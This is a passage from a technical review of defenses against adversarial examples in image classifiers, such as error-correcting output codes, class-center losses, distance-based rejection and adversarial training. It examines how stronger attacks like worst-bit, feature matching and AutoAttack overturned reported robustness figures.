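
- They ran the attack toward each of the nine wrong classes.
- They repeated each of these runs from five random starting points.
- They counted an image as fooled if any step along the way had fooled the network, even if the last one did not.

That is 45 runs of 100 steps per image, and accuracy fell below 5%. They describe these additions as routine tricks that usually gain a few percentage points each, but do not say how much each one contributed here. Checking every step makes particular sense with an inconsistent objective, because a run can flip enough bits to change the label and then undo some of those flips while raising the margin further.

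The NeurIPS reviewers of Verma and Swami's paper saw the danger of weak attacks but missed the flaw in the network's output. One reviewer asked for results on CIFAR-10 and for attacks stronger than plain PGD, and Verma and Swami added both. Under the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, then near the top of the public leaderboards, their 32-bit ensemble kept 53.9% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The reviewer called this "a big improvement" and raised the score, and a second reviewer also found the CIFAR-10 results convincing. But the new attack follows gradients, as PGD does, and if the network's output hides them, a more sophisticated way of following them is unlikely to help much.

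### Attacking the worst bit first

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues designed a different attack in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. It aims for a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error, and it looks for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed bound. If $t_i$ is bit $i$ of the target codeword, written as −1 or +1, the attack minimizes

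$$\|\delta\|_2 - \lambda \min\Big(\min_i\, 2\,t_i\, s_i(x+\delta),\ c\Big).$$

The product $t_i s_i$ is positive when bit $i$ agrees with the target and negative when it does not. The inner minimum selects the bit that agrees least with the target, so the attack increases that bit's product until another bit's is the lowest. It stops increasing the products once they have all reached the threshold $c$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the attack's success against the size of the perturbation, and a binary search finds a good value.

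Suppose three logits, multiplied by the target bits, are −4, −1 and 3. The attack first raises the −4. Once that value passes −1, the second value is the lowest, so the attack switches to raising that one. It does not target the third because that bit already matches the target.

This objective uses the raw logits, so neither saturation nor the logarithms can mask the gradient. It is also consistent, since a positive minimum means that every bit matches the target codeword and the decoder must return the target class. One large logit can't make up for the others. However, the attack aims to flip more bits than necessary. With a 16-bit Hadamard code, flipping five of the eight bits that differ between the cat and dog codewords is enough to put dog ahead, but the attack targets all eight.

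Zhang and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 16-bit codes, and on 32 classes of traffic signs with a 32-bit code. Their ensembles had a separate branch for every bit, whereas Verma and Swami used one network for several bits. The branches shared the first six layers of a 16-layer network. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class.

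The table gives the success rates with their strongest settings. The number in brackets is the typical change to a pixel value, as a root mean square in brightness levels out of 255, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they report. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to the coded networks by replacing its logits with the inner products from the decoder.

| Dataset | Worst-bit attack, coded network | Carlini-Wagner attack, coded network | Carlini-Wagner attack, ordinary network |
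|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% (3.1) | 92.6% (3.6) | 100% (2.6) |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% (2.9) | 42.3% (2.8) | 81.5% (1.9) |
| MNIST | 72.3% (19) | 57.6% (24) | 78.0% (14) |

On CIFAR-10 the code gave very little protection. The attack reached its target on almost every image, with changes about a fifth larger than for an ordinary network. These results can't be converted into robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attack limits the total change to an image and may alter a few pixels by much more than eight levels.

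The traffic signs are a better test of the idea that longer codes give more protection, which Verma and Swami had suggested for harder datasets. The 32-bit code resisted the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded on fewer than half of the images, but not the attack on the worst bit. Much of the longer code's apparent benefit therefore came from making one particular attack harder. Attacks on the ordinary network needed smaller changes, so the code may still have had a modest effect, but its size is hard to judge because the averages cover different sets of successful attacks.

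The MNIST results probably overstate the code's robustness. An attack with no fixed limit on the perturbation should eventually fool any network, but this one failed on 22% of the images even against the undefended network. The success rate of the worst-bit attack was also still rising, from 64.6% with 1,000 iterations to 72.3% with 2,000 iterations and a different starting value for $\lambda$.

A third attack, LOTS, also did well on the shorter codes. It takes logits from 50 images of the target class and moves the attacked image's logits toward them. It performed about as well as the worst-bit attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, but reached only 42% on traffic signs. It took about 80 seconds per image, a tenth of the worst-bit attack's time.

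Verma and Swami also claimed that their classifier tends to be unsure when an attack fools it. This was true of the worst-bit attack in its simplest version, with $c = 0$, but not with $c = 5$. With $c = 0$, a bit only has to cross to the target's side of zero, and on CIFAR-10 the network gave the target class an average probability of 0.55. With $c = 5$, every logit has to reach at least 2.5 in the target's favor, where tanh is 0.987, so the output almost equals the target codeword. The average probability was then 0.993, higher than the 0.908 the network gave the correct class on clean images. Raising $c$ from 0 to 5 lowered the success rate only from 88.0% to 82.7% and increased the typical pixel change from 3.0 to 4.3 levels.

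### What a wrong bit costs the attacker

A 16-bit error-correcting code can guarantee the right label when at most three bits are wrong. But the attacker is limited only in how much they can change the pixels, and the code does not limit how many bits a given pixel change can flip.

With only two classes, such as cat and dog, every bit of a 16-bit code represents the same binary task, though some bits may swap the zeros and ones. The two codewords differ in all 16 positions, so the code can correct seven errors. But if the 16 outputs come from the same features, a change that flips one will usually flip them all. One NeurIPS reviewer of Verma and Swami's paper made a similar objection, noting that adversarial examples exist even with two classes, where no interesting codes are available, and describing one of the paper's codes as a plain repetition code. Repetition increases the distance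 between codewords, but it also makes the last layer more sensitive to its input, which seems to cancel the benefit.

Verma and Swami had divided the bits among four networks for this reason, but that helps less than it seems to. Suppose each network predicts four consecutive bits of the 16-bit Hadamard code. For 8 of the 45 pairs of classes, all eight differing bits belong to two of the networks. The other two networks have the same targets for both classes, so they can't help tell them apart. An attacker who flips all four bits of one of the two networks that differ makes the classes score equally, and then needs to flip only one bit of the other. For the remaining 37 pairs, each network holds two of the eight differing bits, so the attacker has to affect at least three networks.

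Zhang and colleagues attacked networks in which the bit classifiers shared their early layers. The separate branches for each bit also started from the same weights, because the group fine-tuned them all from one ordinary classifier. Philippon and Gagné blame this kind of sharing for the weakness of earlier codes, since it lets one perturbation fool many bit classifiers at once.

Yet Zhang and colleagues also observed that an attack could change one bit while leaving the others almost untouched. They attribute this to the bits being trained separately, and they built their attack around it. The bits' independence was supposed to protect the classifier by forcing the attacker to attack each bit separately, but it also means that flipping a new bit does not undo the earlier flips.

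The total change needed then grows more slowly than the number of bits to flip. If each flip takes a change of the same Euclidean length, and the changes for different bits are at right angles, five flips need a combined change $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times as long as a single flip. For a 32-bit Hadamard code, where the attacker needs nine flips, the factor is 3. If a very small change is enough to fool an undefended bit classifier, a change three times as long is still small enough for an attacker to use.

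## Does rejecting inputs far from every class help?

Supporters of distance-based heads argue that even if an attacker pushes a cat picture out of the cat region, its features will probably land far from every class center or codeword, so the classifier can refuse to answer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues base this argument on the assumption that atypical patterns usually fall outside the clusters formed during training.

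Rejection can work well on unusual inputs that nobody has optimized to fool the network. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey, in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), gave the steering network of a small model car an RBF output layer with a rejection class, and laid black lines across the track. The lines made the car crash under the ordinary network, but the RBF version detected them and stopped the car. On 908 clean images and 120 with lines, its F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms, was 93.5%. However, the group placed the lines by hand and did not search for lines that the network would accept.

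### What the attacker now has to do

If a classifier can reject inputs, an attacker has to find one that it both accepts and mislabels. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success for the defender, so a classifier can look robust simply by rejecting many inputs. An evaluation therefore has to report the share of clean images that the classifier rejects as well as the robust error, which is the share of test images for which an attacker can find an accepted, mislabeled input within the perturbation bound.

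Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a defense as failing on an image if it mislabels or refuses the clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels any perturbed version within the bound. A classifier that refuses every image therefore has an accuracy of zero.

### Matching the features of a real image

The attacker can meet the new requirement by copying an image that the classifier already accepts. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, choose a source image $x$ and a guide image $g$ from another class, and look for the perturbed image $x'$ that minimizes

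$$\|Z_k(x') - Z_k(g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the vector the network computes at layer $k$. The objective contains no class label, yet on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, the network assigned the guide's class in 95% of cases and never the source's.

Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the matched features looked unusual. In 71 of 100 pairs, the attacked image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbors among the training images of the guide's class, and in 95 pairs they shared at least two. The matched features were also about as typical of their surroundings as those of nearby real images. A detector that uses only distances in this layer would therefore have little evidence of the attack.

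Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea against a detector that Roth and colleagues published in 2019. The detector adds random noise to the input and measures how much the top logit's lead shrinks. This test detects standard attacks. PGD makes the network far more confident than it is on clean images, so the lead can shrink much more. Attacks that minimize the change to the input stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label.

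Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the attacked image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this fooled the classifier every time. The detector flagged only 17% of the attacked images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. They then averaged the matching objective over random noise, so that noisy copies of the attacked image would match as well. After this change, the detector flagged none of the attacked images, a lower rate than its false positive rate on clean images. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

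Feature matching also defeated a generative classifier by Li and colleagues with its own detector. Minimizing the detector's statistic directly was slow and did not work. Matching the features of a clean image from another class succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, because everything the classifier and detector computed from those features then matched as well.

The same objective is also suited to evading a distance threshold. Suppose the features of a real dog picture lie 2 units from the dog center, and the classifier rejects anything more than 3 units from every center. If the attacker alters a cat picture so that its features are within 1 unit of the dog picture's, they are at most 3 units from the dog center, so the classifier accepts the cat as a dog. With MMC the attacker doesn't need a guide image, because the direct attack on the class centers already minimizes the distance that a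 threshold would check. Tramèr and colleagues report the labels this attack produced but not the final distances, so we can't tell from their result how many of the attacked images a threshold would have caught.

A threshold makes the attacker's task only somewhat harder. The MMC centers are 14.9 apart. Features that start on the cat center have to move 7.45 to change the label, and 11.9 to come within 3 of the dog center. Shrinking the threshold almost to zero would raise the second distance to about 14.9, twice the first, but the classifier would then reject almost every clean image. If the necessary pixel change grew in proportion, the average of 0.17 that Pang and colleagues measured would at most double to 0.34, which is still small.

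Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that it is hard to match another class's logits on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect that their logit-matching attack would probably fail if the detector of Roth and colleagues were added to such a network. They leave open whether a better attack exists.

### Distance-based rejection under attack

OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) resembles a class-center head with rejection. It computes the mean logits of each class over correctly classified training images, compares a new input's logits with these means, and estimates the probability that the input belongs to no known class. OpenMax did well in the original tests, which used adversarial images made for an ordinary softmax network.

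Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenMax again with LOTS, the attack that Zhang and colleagues later used on output codes. They took eight ImageNet photographs and tried to get each one classified as each of the 999 other classes, targeting either artificial logits or the mean logits that OpenMax uses. The table gives the average success rate over the eight photographs.

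| Logits that the attack aims for | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for the target class, −100 for all others | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Mean logits of the target class | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The artificial logits lie far from those of any real image, so OpenMax often withheld the target label. Aiming at the class mean instead removed that protection. For a photograph of a marmot, the share of classes the attack could reach rose from 64.5% to 99.5%. OpenMax had correctly labeled two images of random noise as unknown, but the attack could make it assign each one to any of about 95% of the known classes. The attack had no fixed perturbation bound, so these figures are not robust accuracies. Still, the perturbed photographs scored about 0.99 on a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

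*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) uses more than the last layer, citing earlier findings that even small perturbations can make an adversarial example indistinguishable there from real images of the target class. The defense trains a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel on each of three layers. These SVMs score an input by its distances to stored training examples, so the scores fall off far from the training data. A fourth RBF SVM combines the three outputs and rejects the input if no class scores above a threshold, set to reject 10% of clean images.

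Sotgiu and colleagues attacked this system on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with full knowledge of it. As the perturbations grew, the system at first rejected more inputs, because their features moved away from the training data. At still larger perturbations, the features were close to training examples of another class, and the system could no longer detect the adversarial inputs. Using three layers worked slightly better than using only the last one, and both worked better than no defense.

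These results are probably too favorable to the defense, because the attack maximizes the best wrong class's score minus the true class's score and ignores the rejection threshold. Suppose the true class is cat and the system rejects any input whose highest score is below 0.5. An input that scores 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for cat is a successful attack, with a gap of 0.5. An input that scores 0.3 for dog and −0.6 for cat ranks higher under the attack's objective, with a gap of 0.9, but the system rejects it. The scoring also favors the defense, because rejecting a clean image counts as an error, while rejecting the same image after even the smallest perturbation counts as correct.

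In *FADER* (2020), Crecchi, Melis and colleagues replaced the support vector machines in such detectors with small RBF networks whose centers move during training. This reduced the number of stored examples by a factor of up to 73 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. They report that accuracy did not fall on clean or attacked images, even under an adaptive attack they designed. They aimed to make existing detectors faster, so their results are evidence that RBF networks can match those detectors with less computation, but not that they resist attacks much better.

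### Why strong detection would be surprising

Detectors had a poor record well before this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them, and many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Tramèr later gave a general reason to doubt strong claims of this kind. He proved that anyone with a classifier that can refuse, and that is robust at a bound of $\epsilon$, can build from it an ordinary classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier works as follows:

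1. Run the original classifier on the input. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the original classifier is robust on a cat picture $x$. It labels $x$ "cat", and it either refuses any image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ or labels it "cat". The attacker now moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the original classifier accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is "cat". If it refuses, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may find a different accepted image $x'$, but then

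$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ also has the label "cat". The new classifier is therefore correct for every attack on $x$ within $\epsilon/2$, and its clean accuracy is at least as high as the original's.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If any two codewords differ in at least eight positions, the receiver can detect up to seven wrong bits but correct only three.

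Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, the generative classifier of Li and colleagues had a claimed accuracy of at least 80% with rejection at a bound of 26/255. That implies a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, where the best one Tramèr knew of reached 44%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The theorem does not prove that good detectors are impossible. It also does not give a practical classifier, because the search in step 2 is far too hard to carry out reliably with a deep network.

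The MNIST claim for one of these detectors, by Raghuram and colleagues, could not have been right. It covered perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace an image with one of a different digit.

The argument depends on whether unlimited computing time at classification would make a classifier much more robust. If it would, a good detector need not be surprising. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows, but the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power, and the search in step 2 adds no training data. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones.

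Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. The claims of Roth and colleagues implied robust accuracy of at least 66% at 4/255, which looked plausible because it was below the best classifier's 79%. Logit matching still reduced the detection rate to zero. A claim that an RBF head with rejection kept 60% accuracy at 8/255 would also pass, and would still need testing with an adaptive attack. The check can't be applied to the deep-RBF results, because the attacks had no fixed bound.

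Rejection may still help within the factor of two. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can serve as a detector at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input with a differently labeled neighbor within $\epsilon/2$. Certified results on CIFAR-10, which carry mathematical guarantees, fit this well. One classifier kept 39% accuracy at 4/255, and another group's detector kept 37% at 8/255.

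### Accepting only exact codewords

A code-based classifier can be stricter and accept an input only if every bit matches a codeword. Tramèr and colleagues propose this as an exercise for their readers. They say it will clearly lower accuracy and ask whether it would increase robustness, but they don't give an answer.

The loss of clean accuracy could be large, because the strict rule doesn't correct any bit errors. If each bit of a 16-bit code is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are right for only 44% of images, while the ordinary decoder would classify at least 99.3% correctly. With 32 bits, the strict rule would accept only 19% of images under their correct label. In practice, bit errors tend to occur together on difficult images, so the actual loss would probably be smaller, but a longer code would still increase it.

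In return, the attacker has to flip all eight bits that separate the cat and dog codewords instead of five. If the changes that flip different bits are again equally long and at right angles, the total change grows by about a quarter, from $\sqrt5$ to $\sqrt8$ times the length of one such change. For a 32-bit code, the attacker needs 16 flips instead of 9, and the total change grows by a third.

The worst-bit attack by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how well the strict rule would work, because the attack is designed to make every bit match the target. The version that required a clear margin on each bit succeeded on 82.7% of CIFAR-10 images, and the network's confidence in the target class was close to 100%. A single wrong bit usually lowers that confidence a lot, so most of these images must have matched the whole codeword, and the strict rule would have accepted them.

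## What robustness remains with independent classifiers or adversarial training

Attacks defeated class centers and codes because small changes to the pixels could still move an image's features from one class to another. Preventing this requires changing what the network learns before the output layer. Philippon and Gagné tried using a separate network for each bit of a code, while other groups kept a new output layer and added adversarial training. Some robustness remained in both cases. But the robustness of the separate networks was measured with attacks that leave out several standard steps, and most of the robustness of the adversarially trained networks comes from that training.

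### A separate network for every bit

Tramèr and colleagues had cut the accuracy of Verma and Swami's coded ensemble to below 5%. Philippon and Gagné suspected that it failed because several bits shared each feature extractor, so they varied the amount of sharing. For a 16-bit code, they trained four extractors serving four bits each, eight serving two each, or sixteen separate networks with one bit each. Every network has eleven convolutional layers, and bits that share an extractor share the first nine.

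They generated the codewords at random, requiring any two to differ in at least half their positions. They also chose the columns so that no two networks learn the same task or exactly opposite ones. For comparison, they trained ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks, in which each network has a softmax over all ten classes and the ensemble sums the probabilities.

They attacked 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with seven variants of PGD, each with 200 steps and a bound of 0.031. Each variant used either cross-entropy or the margin loss. Some removed the tanh from the decoder in case it masked the gradient, and some used early stopping, meaning that the attack returned the last perturbation that fooled the network, even if later ones did not. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy, in percent, under the variant that lowered it most.

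| Code length | Four bits per extractor | Two bits per extractor | One network per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 bits | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 bits | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

The ordinary ensemble of 16 networks fell to 0.0%, so many networks alone are not enough. This comparison is fairer than Verma and Swami's but still not fully controlled, because the coded networks trained for 1,000 epochs with a hinge loss on each bit, and the ordinary ones for 400 with cross-entropy.

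With sixteen extractors each, the 64-bit code (four bits per extractor) has an accuracy of 5.6%, the 32-bit code (two bits) 11.7% and the 16-bit code (one bit) 26.4%. The number of extractors therefore seems to matter less than how finely each one has to separate the classes. Four bits can form 16 patterns, enough to tell all ten classes apart, so an extractor that serves four bits may learn much the same features as an ordinary classifier. An extractor for one bit only has to divide the classes into two groups. Song and colleagues make a similar argument about codes with more than two symbols. They prove that a classifier with more possible outputs can give more information about the class, and they expect this to make it less robust.

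Longer codes did not make the separate networks more robust. The drop from 26.4% to 23.6% is small, since the sampling error on 2,000 images is about two points either way. The decline was clearer under Carlini and Wagner's attack with a Euclidean bound of 1.0, which left accuracies of 27.0%, 20.9% and 16.3% for 16, 32 and 64 bits. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to how similar the columns of the longer codes are. Any two columns in their 16-bit code differ in at least three classes, but for 64 bits they required a difference of only one. Two networks with such similar tasks will probably learn similar features and fail on the same images.

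The advantage over ordinary ensembles was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. At a perturbation bound of 0.06, sixteen separate networks kept 29.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary ensemble of sixteen.

Song and colleagues had found the opposite, that separate networks do much worse under PGD than networks that share layers. Their attack left out the unstable logarithm and used the margin loss, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended, but it kept the tanh, which saturates at the large logits that their training encourages. Philippon and Gagné's finding deserves more weight because removing the tanh barely changed their result for separate networks.

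### How many bits an attack flips

Philippon and Gagné also counted how many output bits differed from the true codeword after each attack. An attack on their 16-bit code must flip at least four bits to have a chance of changing the label. When bits shared extractors, the counts peaked at eight, the smallest distance between two codewords. The attacks therefore often turned the whole output into another class's codeword, as we would expect when several bits depend on the same features.

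With sixteen separate networks, the counts were more spread out. They had a small peak near four and no peak at eight, so a perturbation that fooled a few networks often left the others correct. The counts were less spread out for the 32-bit and 64-bit codes, which fits their lower accuracy.

Philippon and Gagné use these counts of flipped bits to measure diversity among the networks, but a low count can result from a poorly optimized attack as well as from a diverse ensemble. Judging by the counts, a classifier that accepts only exact codewords would probably reject more of these attacks when the networks are separate. However, the attacks did not aim for exact codewords, and an attacker who knew the rule would aim for them.

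### How far to trust the 26.4%

These attacks are better than those in the original papers on codes. Philippon and Gagné avoided the logarithm, tried two losses and tested whether the tanh masked the gradient. They found that the accuracy of every ensemble falls to about 0% at a bound of 0.08, and concluded that masking has at most a very limited effect. This fall rules out the kind of failure that left Verma and Swami's network with 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5. But accuracy with the prototype conformity loss also fell to zero as the bound grew, and that defense still failed at the usual bound.

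The results with early stopping suggest that a better optimizer would find more adversarial examples. Against the sixteen separate networks, the attack with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 41.8% at its final step and to 26.6% with early stopping. On about 15% of the images, it therefore found an adversarial example and then lost it, ending with a lower margin loss than it had already reached. A likely cause is the step size, which stayed at a third of the bound throughout and could make the attack jump back and forth over a small region of adversarial examples. The PGD variants in AutoAttack shrink their steps to avoid this.

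Cross-entropy had a further problem with longer codes, possibly because of rounding. At a logit of 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero, tanh is 0.76. In a 32-bit code, the true class of a clean image then leads every other class by at least 2 × 16 × 0.76 ≈ 24, so each wrong class has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. The computer rounds the true class's probability to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower its score. In a 16-bit code the lead is about 12, and the wrong classes are still likely enough to prevent this rounding. The results fit this explanation. With early stopping, cross-entropy left 26.4% accuracy for 16 bits, 31.4% for 32 bits and 34.0% for 64 bits, while the margin loss left 26.6%, 25.0% and 23.6%.

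Philippon and Gagné don't report results for multi-targeted attacks, random restarts, gradient-free attacks or AutoAttack. They give accuracy separately for each attack, and the share of images that survive every attack can only be the same or lower. They used only one of the three additions that cut the original code's accuracy from below 20% to below 5%, the check for success at every step. The true figure may therefore be well below 26.4%. The advantage of separate networks over shared ones is more reliable because every ensemble faced the same attacks.

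In 2019, Pang and colleagues published a method that trains the members of an ordinary ensemble to differ from one another, and reported 30.4% accuracy under attack at a perturbation bound of 0.02. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0.00% with AutoAttack, and reduced the accuracy of a version with adversarial training from 34.0% to 1.02%.

### Adversarial training for each bit

Song and colleagues adversarially trained their coded ensemble on examples designed to fool its final decision. Philippon and Gagné argue that this teaches most of the networks very little. An attack on a 16-bit ensemble may succeed with only four or five wrong bits, so the other networks can end up training on images that do not fool them.

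They therefore ran PGD against each network separately, using that network's loss, and trained it on the resulting perturbed images. Each step should take about as much computation as before, since the gradient of the ensemble's decision also passes through all sixteen networks. The table compares the two methods' accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 under early-stopped PGD with cross-entropy.

| Training examples fool | PGD steps in training | Clean | Under attack |
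|---|---|---|---|
| Each network | 2 | 80.7 | 41.6 |
| Each network | 5 | 75.2 | 44.2 |
| The whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5 | 34.2 |
| The whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2 | 36.4 |
| The whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5 | 34.8 |

With two steps, attacking each network instead of the whole ensemble raised robust accuracy from 34.2% to 41.6% at almost the same clean accuracy. Even ten steps against the whole ensemble gave less robustness than two steps against each network, so the choice of target mattered more than the number of steps. Two steps, each a third of the bound, can't move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, which may explain why five steps gave more robustness but lower clean accuracy.

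These results do not show that the code adds anything to adversarial training, because Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train an ordinary network of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has an ordinary softmax head, keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.1% on clean images. The coded ensemble needed five training steps to reach similar accuracy under a weaker test, and its clean accuracy was twelve points lower. The architectures differ, so this comparison doesn't show whether the code helps either.

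Song and colleagues compared their code with an ordinary 20-layer network. For adversarial training, they used 50 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.04, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They tested with 200 steps at a bound of 0.03. Under this attack, the ordinary network was 51.9% accurate after adversarial training. Accuracy with their code was 59.6% without adversarial training and 69.4% with it.

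The 69.4% is hard to believe. The coded network has fewer than half a million parameters, while the best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, which was much larger and trained with extra images, kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Philippon and Gagné's coded ensemble kept only 34% to 36% when they also trained it against the whole ensemble's decision. Song and colleagues' figure is more likely due to the saturated tanh in their decoder than to a seventeen-point benefit from the code.

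### Adversarial training with the MMC loss

The MMC loss places no limit on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features, but adversarial training adds one. Suppose training includes both a clean image $x$ and an attacked version $x^*$ of it. Pang and colleagues point out that

$$\|Z(x) - \mu_y\|^2 + \|Z(x^*) - \mu_y\|^2 \ge \tfrac12\|Z(x) - Z(x^*)\|^2.$$

The left side is twice the sum of the two MMC losses. If training makes this sum small, the two images must have similar features. This is a good reason to expect the MMC loss and adversarial training to work well together, at least against perturbations like those the training attack finds.

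Pang and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made with ten steps of either untargeted or targeted PGD. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent on clean images and under 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

| Training | Clean | Bound 8/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, untargeted examples | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| MMC, untargeted examples | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |
| Softmax, targeted examples | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
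| MMC, targeted examples | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |

The last row looks suspicious. Doubling the bound lowered the softmax network's accuracy by almost 32 points but the MMC network's by only 8. The untargeted attack on the MMC networks again used the inconsistent MMC objective. For the network in the last row, a targeted attack at 16/255 left accuracy at 44.7%, slightly lower than the untargeted attack did. An effective untargeted attack would have reduced accuracy at least as much as the targeted one.

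Carlini and Wagner's attack is more informative because it used the margin loss. Training on untargeted adversarial examples raised the average Euclidean change that fooled the network almost tenfold for softmax, from 0.07 to 0.68. For MMC, the change rose from 0.17 to 0.73, 7% higher than for softmax. MMC helped more when the training examples were targeted, raising the change from 0.63 with softmax to 0.85.

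Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained MMC network with 80.89% clean accuracy. Its accuracy at 8/255 fell from the reported 55.0% to 43.48%. The individual attacks suggest that MMC still masked the gradient of cross-entropy:

| Attack | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD variant with cross-entropy | 57.07 | 44.75 |
| PGD variant with targeted DLR loss | 43.50 | 44.28 |
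| FAB, targeted | 44.06 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 49.73 | 53.10 |
| All four combined | 43.48 | 44.04 |

Attacks using the cross-entropy loss and the DLR loss leave the ordinary network with almost the same accuracy. For MMC, the two accuracies differ by nearly 14 points, and Square Attack lowers accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack does, even though it uses no gradients.

Adversarial training raised MMC's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 43.48%, so it produced robustness that MMC alone did not. It is less clear whether MMC contributed anything, because Croce and Hein did not test Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained softmax network. In the same evaluation, several ordinary adversarially trained networks scored three to five points below their reported accuracy. A similar loss would have left the softmax network at about 49% to 51%, well above MMC. This estimate is rough,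 but MMC's reported 1.1-point advantage over softmax is weak evidence of a benefit, since AutoAttack lowered MMC's accuracy by 11.5 points.

### Normalized features and weights

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, designed an output layer specifically for adversarial training. An ordinary logit without an offset is

$$w_k \cdot z = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k,$$

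where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. Hypersphere embedding divides the features and every weight vector by their lengths, so only the cosines remain.

The cat picture from the first section has features $(2, 1)$, and the weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ for cat, $(0, 1)$ for dog and $(-1, 2)$ for truck. Their cosines with the features are 0.89, 0.45 and 0. Doubling the features doesn't change the cosines, so the network can't enlarge the margin by scaling the features, as it can with an ordinary head.

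During training, the method subtracts a margin $m$ from the true class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by a scale $s$ before the softmax. With $s = 10$ and $m = 0.2$, the cat's probability is 0.92, compared with 0.99 without the margin. This lower probability raises the loss, so training keeps pushing the features toward the cat vector's direction.

Pang and colleagues give two main reasons to expect more robustness. First, without offsets, changing the length of the features never changes the label, so any part of the training attack's gradient step that changes their length is wasted. Normalization removes that part, so a short attack can produce stronger training examples. Second, an ordinary network can keep lowering the loss on easy images by lengthening their features, which can make training focus less on hard images. With normalization, the loss depends on a cosine, which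 cannot exceed 1, so easy images soon contribute little and the hard images, mostly the attacked ones, get more weight.

They added hypersphere embedding to three kinds of adversarial training. The first is ordinary PGD training. The second, adversarial logit pairing, also penalizes differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. The third, TRADES, trains for correct labels on clean images and for similar predictions on attacked ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, without and with hypersphere embedding. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of the paper's eight attacks.

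| Training method | 20-step PGD | Lowest of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.97 → 59.36 | 51.23 → 52.88 |
| Logit pairing | 52.29 → 57.69 | 49.55 → 48.64 |
| TRADES | 56.48 → 62.02 | 53.58 → 53.50 |

The gain of more than five points under PGD mostly disappears under the strongest attack. For TRADES, the gain was still almost six points after 500 steps of PGD, but there was none under FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. Running PGD for longer therefore did not reveal that the gain depended on the attack.

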